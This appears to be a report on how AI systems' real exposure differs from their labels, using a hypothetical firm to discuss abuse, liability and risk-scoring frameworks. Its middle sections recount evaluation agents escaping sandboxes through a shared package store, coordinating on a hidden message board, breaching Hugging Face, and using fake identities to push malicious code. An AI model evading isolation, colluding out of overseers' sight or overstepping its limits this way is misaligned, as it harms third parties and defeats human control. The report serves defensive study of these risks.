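Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distillation attacks on Claude. By Anthropic's count, the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

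Claude requires an account, but Anthropic couldn't tell from these accounts who was using them. Resellers ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, replaced any that Anthropic banned, and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. The campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop them would also have stopped many honest users.

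The prompts looked innocent too. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its reasoning. This looked suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same ability. Anthropic now looks for such patterns, checks certain kinds of account more strictly and shares technical evidence with other developers.

The accusation is based on Anthropic's own records, including internet addresses and account details that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for US export controls on chips, so it benefits if the campaigns look serious. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the other companies' models improved.

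Nobody is likely to distil Tarnbrook's website assistant, since anyone can rent a better model. But a rival consultancy could ask it 5,000 questions and reconstruct most of the documents behind its answers. Tarnbrook can avoid that loss by giving the assistant only text the company would be willing to publish.

### Running up the bill

A public chatbot lets strangers spend the owner's money, because the owner pays for the text the model reads and writes. Unlike the thieves who ran up charges for OpenCode's users, these strangers don't need stolen keys. Someone might send huge messages to Tarnbrook's chatbot out of spite, or connect it to their own app so that Tarnbrook pays for their customers' questions.

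Suppose the assistant normally answers 1,000 questions a day at a penny each, or £10 a day. At 6 pm on a Friday, someone starts a script that sends one very long message every second and requests a very long reply. Each exchange costs 5p. By 9 am on Monday, the script has sent 226,800 messages and cost Tarnbrook £11,340. These figures are invented, but the calculation is easy to repeat with real ones.

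Limiting the length of messages and replies could bring the cost back to a penny per message, for a total of about £2,270. If Tarnbrook also allows each internet address only 50 messages a day, a script on one address can cost it at most 50p a day. An attacker with 1,000 addresses could still cost it £500 a day, so Tarnbrook also needs a limit on total spending, say £50 a day.

The spending limit creates a new weakness, because the attacker can use up the £50 early in the morning and leave everyone else without an assistant. Tarnbrook could reduce the harm by switching to a page of fixed answers and a phone number when the money runs out. An alert at £25 would give an engineer time to look at the traffic before then. If the assistant can use tools, each message also needs a limit on tool calls, since one question could otherwise set off dozens.

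### Who answers for what the chatbot says

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

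In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The chatbot linked to a page with the correct information, but this didn't help Air Canada, because customers have no reason to think that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

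The case gives other companies only limited guidance. The tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia, and Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on contract terms without supplying a copy. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clear warning or a well-written contract would protect a better-prepared company.

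Tarnbrook's lawyers would still worry about the general reasoning. Air Canada had to pay only a few hundred dollars for a false answer about a fare, but wrong information about scaffolding could kill someone. On safety questions, the assistant could quote approved text word for word and refuse to judge whether a particular structure is safe. It should tell the tenant with the cracked ceiling to leave the room and call the emergency number. If someone seems to be asking about a bridge because they are thinking of harming themselves, it should respond with care and direct them to a crisis line or emergency services.

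Some laws add further duties. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people are told they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. A label such as "AI assistant" is easy to add but does not make a dangerous answer safer. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, and owners should check whether the 2026 amendments changed it. China has had separate rules for human-like AI services since July 2026.

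### Why removing access often beats adding filters

Tarnbrook's website assistant still has the email connector and the travel credential it needed when only staff used it. If the engineers keep both and buy a filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attacks, about ten of every 10,000 attempts will still get through, and any of them might reach the mailboxes of 2,000 employees.

Now suppose they remove the connector and the credential instead of buying a filter. All 10,000 attempts might fool the model, but none can make it read an email, because the system can no longer open a mailbox.

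Tarnbrook could review the assistant's connections one at a time.

| Connection | Who needs it | What Tarnbrook does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff mailboxes | Staff | Removes the connector and revokes its credential |
| Travel account | Staff | Removes the connector and revokes its credential |
| Client project files | Clients with accounts | Keeps them in the clients' version, behind a login |
| Published guidance and project pages | Visitors | Gives the assistant a read-only copy |
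| Enquiry form | Visitors | Lets the assistant draft an enquiry, which the visitor checks and sends |

Messages sent through the enquiry form go to staff, whose more powerful assistant reads their email. An attacker could use the form to send that assistant hidden instructions, so Tarnbrook should treat enquiries as outside content, as it does any other email from a stranger.

The website version should also run under its own account on a separate server, so that an engineer who adds a tool for staff doesn't accidentally give it to the public. Its instructions shouldn't contain passwords or other confidential information, since a visitor may get the model to repeat them.

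The drawback of removing access is that a visitor can no longer ask the website assistant about his own project and has to log in to the clients' version instead. If a public service must make an irreversible change, such as cancelling a booking, the software should verify the customer outside the chat and ask for confirmation.

An assistant with no connectors can still give bad advice, produce obscene text and run up a bill. AI developers have a harder problem, because some of the dangerous information is in the model itself and they can't disconnect it as Tarnbrook disconnects a mailbox. They have to rely more on classifiers.

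### Testing, monitoring and switching off

Before launch, Tarnbrook should ask people who didn't build the assistant to spend a few days trying to break it. They should try known jailbreaks and very long messages, as well as questions that a child or a frightened tenant would ask. The engineers can save the messages that caused failures and test them again whenever they change the model, the instructions or the documents.

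After launch, someone has to watch the traffic as a whole. Warning signs include a sudden rise in spending, hundreds of visitors sending nearly identical messages, and a long series of blocked messages that change a little each time. The conversation logs need the same protection as the staff assistant's logs.

A company that rents its model has another reason to watch for abuse, because the supplier may hold it responsible for what its visitors do. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly ask for dangerous help. Business customers can attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole business. On a site without logins, the identifier might cover only a browser session, which a persistent visitor can easily restart, but it would still help OpenAI tell a single abusive visitor from the rest of Tarnbrook's traffic.

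Visitors need a way to report a bad answer, ideally a link beside the answer that attaches the conversation to the report. Security researchers such as Carroll and Curry need a published address for reporting flaws, and an employee has to read the reports. OpenAI has a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock. Tarnbrook can't afford that, but it can make sure someone on call has the authority to switch the assistant off without waiting for a meeting.

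The off switch has to work on the server. If an engineer only removes the chat window from the web page, a script that sends requests directly to the server can still get answers. Tarnbrook should test the switch by running such a script, turning the assistant off and checking that the answers stop. Visitors should then see the fixed answers and the phone number, with the emergency advice at the top.

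## How a system's real exposure comes to differ from its label

Tarnbrook's "internal" label on an assistant is a claim about who can send the assistant requests and what it connects to. The claim may be false from the first day because somebody misconfigured the system. It can become false later, when an engineer adds a connector or forgets to remove one. An agent can also make it false by getting past the limits on its network access. In all these cases, the owner keeps relying on controls meant for a less exposed system.

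### Open from the first day: OpenClaw and Lilli

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people install themselves for tasks such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. Its owner manages it through a web-based control panel. In early 2026, the security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for these panels, recognising them by features such as their icon. It found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

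A default setting caused many of these exposures. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that a new OpenClaw panel accepts connections from every network its computer is attached to. That may do little harm on a laptop behind a home router, but on a rented server it can put the panel on the open internet. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* reports that many of the exposed instances were at large cloud and hosting companies. Their owners probably thought of them as private assistants. An OpenClaw agent that reads email is already hybrid, and it is public if strangers can also give it orders through its panel.

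The scan counted panels that responded, some of which may still require a password, and it doesn't show what each agent could reach or whether it was only an experiment. Estimates of how many instances were vulnerable also conflict. SiliconANGLE reports that an attacker could run code on 12,812 instances (32% of the total), but also that 63% of deployments were exploitable. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%. Another 549 instances correlated with earlier breaches, though this doesn't establish that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

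The total was also out of date almost immediately. SecurityScorecard notes that exposure usually falls after a first scan as owners apply fixes, but this time it grew because more people were installing the software. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, a press report from the same week, gave a figure more than three times as high.

The consulting firm McKinsey required a login for its internal assistant, Lilli, but not for every part of it. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the startup CodeWall describes an attack its automated agent carried out in February 2026, starting with no credentials. The agent found more than 200 addresses where Lilli's software accepted requests, 22 of which didn't require a login. One of the 22 had a SQL injection flaw. Within two hours, CodeWall writes, the agent could read and change the whole production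 database.

CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages and records of 57,000 user accounts in the database. The database also held the instructions that governed Lilli's answers, so an attacker could have rewritten them and quietly changed the advice consultants received. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, regards the flaws as ordinary web failures that happened to reach an AI system, much like those at McHire.

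McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considers the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence. The two companies' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CodeWall's totals describe what its agent could have read, and CodeWall says it opened only what it needed to confirm the flaws. Both companies also have an interest in their version, since CodeWall sells this kind of testing and McKinsey has clients to reassure.

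CodeWall reports that 1.1 million files had passed through outside AI services, which would make Lilli hybrid rather than strictly internal, even with a working login. The 22 unprotected addresses also made part of it public. Anyone who checked only the front page would have seen just the login. CodeWall writes that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in over two years.

### Drift: new users and forgotten triggers

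A label can also become wrong without anyone changing the AI system. Suppose Tarnbrook's handbook assistant answers questions in a staff chat channel. A project team invites a client's surveyor into the channel to discuss a drainage problem because it's easier than emailing him. The surveyor can now question the assistant, so it is external, but the person who invited him had no reason to tell the security team.

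Failing to remove something can have the same effect. Suppose an engineer builds an agent that files survey reports when triggered by a *webhook*, a request that a survey company's software sends to a certain web address. The survey contract ends and the engineer changes jobs, but the agent still has its credential for the project files and still starts when a request arrives.

Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that about 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days. The figure comes from Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Outsiders could start about a quarter of these dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, which gives the agent no way to check who sent the request. In some cases, they needed only the web address. These figures imply that about 19% of all enabled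 agents were both idle and open to outsiders.

A dormant agent remains dangerous because its credentials still work. Arrakis found keys or tokens that never expired in the settings of 19% of all the agents it examined. Its chief executive, Tal Baron, said of the typical unused agent that "in most companies nobody owns it."

These figures describe one vendor's customers, who may not be typical, and the vendor benefits if the problem looks large. The 60-day limit also counts a healthy agent that runs once a quarter as dormant, but quarterly schedules can't explain most of the inactivity because 44% of agents had not run in 180 days. Other results depend on broad categories, such as Arrakis's finding that 70% of agents had a "sensitive" connection, which includes connections to marketing platforms. The study also counted the agents outsiders could start, without measuring how many they did start.

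An open webhook's effect on a system's tier depends on what passes through it. If outsiders can only trigger a fixed task, such as a nightly backup, they can waste money or cause disruption but can't send text to the model. If they can send it text, the system is at least hybrid, and if they also get the results, it is public.

### OpenAI's agents and the package store

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) at first called the setting "a highly isolated environment". Each agent had its own sandbox and was meant to work alone. Agents could install software through a package store, an internal service that fetched packages from the internet.

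OpenAI had turned off the filters that its public products use to block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks it set may also have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

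The isolation failed at the package store. Many agents shared one login to it and could leave files there for others to read, so they used it as a message board. Agents also found previously unknown flaws in the store and used them to reach the internet. They then used other people's exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Help Net Security, citing METR's investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

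OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report.

| Date (2026) | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw agents reach the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run didn't need to stop |
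| 4–5 July | The package store failed, and investigators found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

By 19 July, agents had been reaching the internet again for 11 days. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. It had used AI tools to pick the attack out of thousands of signals, according to Bloch in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

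Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The public evidence about May and June comes mainly from OpenAI, because it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model that had driven most of the attack. It announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and much more automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It also maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight.

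Bloch, a lawyer, argues that a sandbox doesn't justify weakening other safeguards without assessing the new risks. OpenAI couldn't have measured what the models could do with its blocking filters on. But a monitor that only alerted staff would not have affected the test results.

The test environment was arguably never internal in this report's sense, because the package store brought in software from outside and could send requests out. A strict reviewer would have classed the whole arrangement as hybrid and asked what else could pass through the store.

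### The UK AISI test and Anthropic's evaluations

A test at UK AISI went wrong later that month, although no agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber filters. The agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. Testers ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

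In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but he refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

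Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also can't tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

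The agents stayed isolated from AISI's own systems, but AISI had wrongly assumed that they would use the internet only for tools. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the agent think there was no solution within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly.

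On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

AISI links its case to incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

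The right fix depends on how the agent got out. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, so OpenAI needed a second one that didn't depend on the first. AISI had opened the connection itself, so it needed to restrict and monitor it. When a test is misconfigured, the fix is to have someone check the settings before the agent starts. At both OpenAI and AISI, the route out existed because agents needed to install software. Loading the tools into the sandbox beforehand and then disconnecting it would have removed that route, but the test would have been less realistic and taken more preparation.

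### Testing exposure from outside and inside

Tarnbrook can test a label from outside by having someone with a home internet connection and no account try to use the system. The tester should send a request to every address where the software accepts requests, not just the login page. This test takes little effort and would probably have caught the open OpenClaw panels and Lilli's 22 unprotected addresses.

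A test from inside establishes what an agent could reach if it tried:

1. An engineer runs a test program in the agent's sandbox, with the agent's own account and permissions.
2. The program tries to contact an internet server that Tarnbrook owns, and internal machines that the agent shouldn't reach, such as payroll.
3. It tries again through each service the agent is allowed to use.
4. It leaves a harmless note in any shared storage. A second program, in another agent's sandbox, looks for the note.
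5. The engineer checks the logs on the receiving machines, because an error message in the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out.
6. She also checks whether anyone on the security team received an alert.

Step 4 would probably have revealed OpenAI's message board. No routine test would reliably have found the unknown flaws in the package store, so the services an agent uses need limits too. If a package store can contact only a short list of package sites, an agent that takes control of it can reach fewer systems through it.

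An internal system should already block outgoing traffic by default, and Tarnbrook should get an alert when a system tries to make a forbidden connection, even if the attempt fails. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent from reaching the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. An alert about the failed attempt could have given someone two days to act before the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers.

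Alerts are useful only if someone acts on them, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff investigated one and let the run continue. Tarnbrook could require whoever is on call to stop the agent before investigating, and to restart it only after finding an innocent explanation. Some false alarms will waste a night's work, which is acceptable for an experiment, but an agent that handles urgent client requests would need a person ready to take over when it is stopped.

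### The NCSC's interim advice

The NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it, but that guidance doesn't appear to be out yet. The NCSC's September advice, described in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, covers using agents to defend networks and doesn't replace the August advice.

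Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then write down what it may do, what it must never do and when it should stop and ask. Long tasks need particular care, because software often shortens an agent's record of earlier work to save space and may drop an important restriction. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, but warns against relying on prompts alone or on the safeguards built into a model.

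The NCSC advises always running agents in a sandbox, with network access denied by default. It describes four levels of network restriction, the lowest of which lets the agent contact anything. At the highest, the agent has no outside connection and uses a model on the organisation's own machines, which is close to a strict version of the internal tier. Tarnbrook's email and travel assistant couldn't work at the highest level, but its access could be limited to the mail server, the travel supplier and the model. The NCSC also describes four levels of separation between the agent's computer and other work, up to dedicated hardware.

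The NCSC accepts that an agent may find a flaw in its sandbox. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each layer is set up correctly. For especially risky work, it prefers a disconnected environment with the tools already downloaded.

Some of its advice is easy for a small firm to follow. An organisation can run new agents only in office hours, when people are there to watch, and allow night and weekend work once the controls have been shown to work. It can also make its agents' outgoing traffic identifiable, so that an outsider who notices something odd knows whom to call. Identifiable traffic might have helped Hugging Face, which had to contain an attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.

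### Reclassification and expiry dates

Tarnbrook should review a system's tier whenever someone adds a tool, a data source or a group of users. The review can be short, since the reviewer only has to repeat the questions that separate the tiers. The examples below all start from the internal handbook assistant.

| Change | New tier | What the review should prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer adds web search | Hybrid | Treat web pages as hostile text and restrict what the assistant can send out |
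| A client's surveyor joins the staff chat channel | External | Remove him from the channel, or separate client and staff data |
| An engineer moves it to a rented server and leaves it open without a login | Public | Close the access and check the logs for strangers |
| The personnel department adds salary files | Still internal | Check permissions during each search |

In the last case, the tier stays the same but the possible harm grows, so a review that checked only the tier would miss the increase.

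Reviews depend on people reporting changes, and the engineer who adds web search may not think of it as a change of tier. Tarnbrook can make the review part of getting a new credential or firewall rule, since the engineer needs these anyway. Software that compares an agent's permissions between releases can catch some of the changes this misses. Neither method would detect the surveyor in the chat channel, so the chat system should also warn when a guest joins a channel with an assistant in it.

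Agents need an expiry date so that forgotten ones don't stay active. Tarnbrook could disable any agent that hasn't run for 90 days and require owners to renew each agent once a year. An agent that prepares the annual accounts would need an exception, or it would be disabled by the time the finance team needed it. If an agent's named owner has left and nobody else wants it, Tarnbrook should remove it.

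When an agent expires, Tarnbrook has to delete its inventory entry and also remove its access by revoking its credentials, closing its webhooks and cancelling its schedules. Tarnbrook could keep the agent's settings for another month in case a team finds that it still needs the agent.

### A tested shutdown

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and it warns that stopping the agent's program may not be enough. The agent may have started other programs, or a webhook may restart it. The NCSC therefore also recommends being able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Cutting off the model is especially useful when many agents share it, because none of them can plan another step without it.

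Tarnbrook should practise shutting down a working agent. An engineer could give the agent a harmless task that takes an hour, start the shutdown partway through and time how long it takes for the last request to stop. She should then wait a day to see whether anything restarts. The logs need to be on a machine the agent can't change, because investigators will need them and a shutdown may erase whatever was in the sandbox.

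The drill should also cover anything the agent left elsewhere. AISI had to work with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove material its agents had put there. At OpenAI, rebuilding the package store in early July erased the message board, but agents had a new one by 8 July, the day after testing resumed. Before restarting an agent, Tarnbrook should therefore find out how it got past its limits and repeat the test from inside the sandbox.

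## How published frameworks score exposure

A company with dozens of AI systems has to decide which to review first. Several published frameworks are meant to help by turning a system's properties into a rating. They use different questions and combine the answers differently, but most give little weight to who can use the system.

### The precedent in software security

Security teams have long rated software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1 includes an *attack vector*, a value for how close an attacker has to get to the flawed software. The last column of the table gives the score for a flaw that is otherwise very serious, meaning it is easy to exploit without an account or a victim's help and can completely compromise the affected system.

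| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Anywhere with a network route to the software | 0.85 | 9.8 |
| Adjacent | On the same local network, or within Bluetooth range | 0.62 | 8.8 |
| Local | Logged in to the machine, or able to get its user to open a file | 0.55 | 8.4 |
| Physical | Touching the machine | 0.2 | 6.8 |

The formula multiplies this value by three others, for the difficulty of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether a victim has to do something. It then adds a figure for the damage. A flaw that requires physical access can still score 6.8 because that requirement lowers only the multiplied part of the score, not the figure for damage.

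Attack vector measures how far away an attacker can be, not how many people could attack. "Network" applies even if the attacker has to be inside the company's own network, so a web flaw would get 0.85 whether it was in Tarnbrook's handbook assistant or on its public website. The scores differ in the value for privileges, which is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.62 if they need an ordinary one. Requiring an account would reduce the highest possible score from 9.8 to 8.8.

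CVSS also rates one flaw at a time. An assistant with no known flaws has no score, even if it reads strangers' emails and can spend the company's money. Most of the AI frameworks therefore rate the system itself.

### ARC: the highest score decides

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, set out a method for agents that organisations build themselves. A reviewer scores the agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, and the rule is simple:

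- **Low risk:** every dimension scores 1.
- **Medium risk:** the highest score is 2.
- **High risk:** at least one dimension scores 3.

The reviewer also chooses one of five levels of autonomy. An agent at the top level, where the user can only watch, is high risk whatever its other scores. The two levels below that can raise a borderline agent from low to medium risk.

Liu and colleagues also average the 12 scores and use a threshold of 1.5 to help separate low from medium. As they state the rule, though, the average can't change the result, because it can't reach 1.5 unless at least one score is 2 or 3.

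The next table applies ARC to Tarnbrook's assistant. The external and public columns assume the staff connectors are still in place. The last column shows the website version after the engineers remove those connectors, leaving only published pages and an enquiry form.

| Dimension | Internal | Hybrid | External | Public | Public, connectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
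| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling (whether one action leads to another) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Blast radius | 1 or 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence (memory) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
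| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **14 or 16** | **27** | **27** | **27** | **16** |
| **Average** | **1.17 or 1.33** | **2.25** | **2.25** | **2.25** | **1.33** |
| **Rating** | **Medium or high** | **High** | **High** | **High** | **High** |

The handbook assistant answers questions and changes nothing, so most of its scores are 1. It scores 2 for remembering the current conversation and 2 for reading an internal document. Its blast radius could be a 1 or a 3, depending on how the reviewer interprets the scale. A wrong answer usually affects only the person who asked, which suggests a 1, but all 2,000 employees use the assistant, and ARC's score for "enterprise-wide" harm is 3.

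At the hybrid stage, the assistant can buy tickets, which counts as full authority to carry out transactions. It also reaches a supplier's system, reads mailboxes across the company and handles employees' passport details. Any one of these would make it high risk.

Opening this assistant to clients, and then to the public, doesn't change any of its ARC scores. None of the 12 dimensions covers who can send requests, and "public-facing" appears only in the description of blast radius, where the assistant already has a 3. ARC also has no dimension for whose content the model reads, so it mostly covers two of the four directions of exposure, namely what the system can reach and, partly, who relies on it.

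### Whether this is a fault or deliberate caution

Liu and colleagues chose this rule because they think no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, which an average could hide. In their example, a system that advises people making decisions averages only 1.42, but they rate it high because it may handle regulated medical or financial data. They acknowledge that strict rules could discourage useful products, and mention speech-recording software in the NHS that went ahead despite high-risk features and now saves clinicians' time. They respond that finding dangerous properties early helps a product last.

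This is a good reason to use ARC to decide which systems need a serious review. Tarnbrook's email and travel assistant needs one regardless of who can log in to it, and a reviewer who missed the danger in ten dimensions would still catch it in the eleventh.

The same rule makes ARC a poor way to rank systems or reward improvements. If Tarnbrook required a person to approve every purchase, limited the assistant to one employee's mailbox at a time and blocked every unnecessary route out, ARC would still rate it high risk because it connects to a travel supplier. Removing the connectors from the website version reduces its total from 27 to 16 but leaves the rating the same, so an engineer who looked only at the rating would have no reason to make this change, even though it is the most useful one available.

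Few systems would score low. Liu and colleagues score typical examples of seven kinds of agent and rate four high, three medium and none low. They rate even a chatbot that remembers the current conversation as medium.

ARC's lack of a question about users is a separate problem that caution doesn't explain. Liu and colleagues plan to cover "external exposure risk" in a future version. Until then, Tarnbrook could use ARC's rating to decide how thorough a review should be and record the exposure tier separately to show which attackers the review must consider.

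### Multiplying and adding

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies its scores instead of taking the highest. The Alliance is a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing. Its assessment has four factors:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact.

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system. Permission is what the system can read and change, and impact is the most harm one incident could plausibly cause. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 3, so the result lies between 1 and 81.

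On one reasonable reading, Tarnbrook's email and travel assistant scores 2 for criticality, since employees could book by phone, and 3 for everything else, for a result of 54. If a person must approve each purchase, autonomy falls to 2 and the result to 36. If the engineers also narrow the assistant's access and separate employees' mailboxes, permission and impact might fall to 2 each, for a result of 16. Each improvement lowers the result, which wouldn't happen with ARC's rating.

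Multiplying the scores can also give a dangerous system a low result. Suppose the stripped-down website assistant gives advice about scaffolding. It has no access to anything important and can't act, so it scores 1 on three factors. It scores 3 for impact because bad advice could kill someone, but its result is 3 out of 81. The Alliance's written description of high risk includes systems whose mistakes can directly cause injury, so the assistant would fit that description despite scoring only 3. The assessment doesn't say which results count as low, medium or high.

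The Cloud Security Alliance describes a five-point scale, but its table has only three points. It also miscalculates the score for one example, an agent that can change access policies in a live system. The example's scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3 multiply to 54, but the document gives 48. Anyone adopting the method should resolve these discrepancies first.

The assessment deliberately starts from the worst possible outcome rather than the likelihood of failure, so it leaves out how many outsiders could attack. Tarnbrook's assistant therefore also scores 54 on the public website if it keeps its connectors.

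*CORTEX* does give exposure its own number, but adds it to five others. It rates a type of failure in a particular setting, such as prompt injection in a public chat assistant. The score runs from 0 to 1:

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R.

U combines the likelihood and impact of the failure. C is the sensitivity of the setting, G is the level of regulation or oversight, T is technical exposure, E is the exposure of the setting where the system runs, and R is the risk that remains after safeguards.

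The calculation for prompt injection in a public assistant goes like this:

1. Likelihood is 5 out of 5 and impact is 4 out of 5. Their product is 20 out of a possible 25, or 0.8.
2. U is 1 − e^(−3 × 0.8), which is 0.909. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.
3. The other values are 0.70 for C, 0.75 for G, 0.60 for T, 0.70 for E and 0.60 for R.
4. The weighted sum is 0.756. Anything from 0.70 to 0.84 is high risk.

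An internal research model in a sandbox gets 0.60 for E instead of 0.70. Since E has a weight of 0.10, that change alone lowers the score by 0.01, to 0.746. Moving E across its full default range, from 0.6 to 0.9, changes the score by only 0.03. If all five settings change to those of the internal model, the score falls by 0.08 to 0.676, which is moderate, and factors other than E account for 0.07 of that drop.

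Adding the terms also means that a failure with zero likelihood can score above minimal risk. *CORTEX* gives some failures a likelihood of zero, which makes U zero, but in a public assistant the other five terms still bring their score to 0.438. Minimal risk requires a score below 0.30. If a failure really can't happen, a formula that multiplied likelihood by the other terms would give a more sensible score.

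### AgentRiskBOM: recording what changes

A *bill of materials* lists what a product contains. Software companies use one to find out which products include a faulty component. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends the idea to what an agent is allowed to do. It records the agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs in a form that a program can read.

The program calculates a score from 0 to 100 using six inputs: autonomy, the most dangerous tool available, data sensitivity, external exposure, lasting memory and weak governance. Governance counts as weaker if, for example, nobody approves risky actions or the agent has no emergency stop. The paper doesn't give the weights, so a reader can't tell how much a public launch would raise the score.

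Dutta and Moharir scored 13 open-source agents, and the average was 53.5. AutoGPT, which has considerable autonomy and powerful tools, scored highest at 71.0 and was the only agent rated high. When they considered only autonomy and tools, seven of the 13 fell into their high-risk group. The other inputs evidently lowered the overall scores of most of those seven. ARC's rule prevents this kind of averaging.

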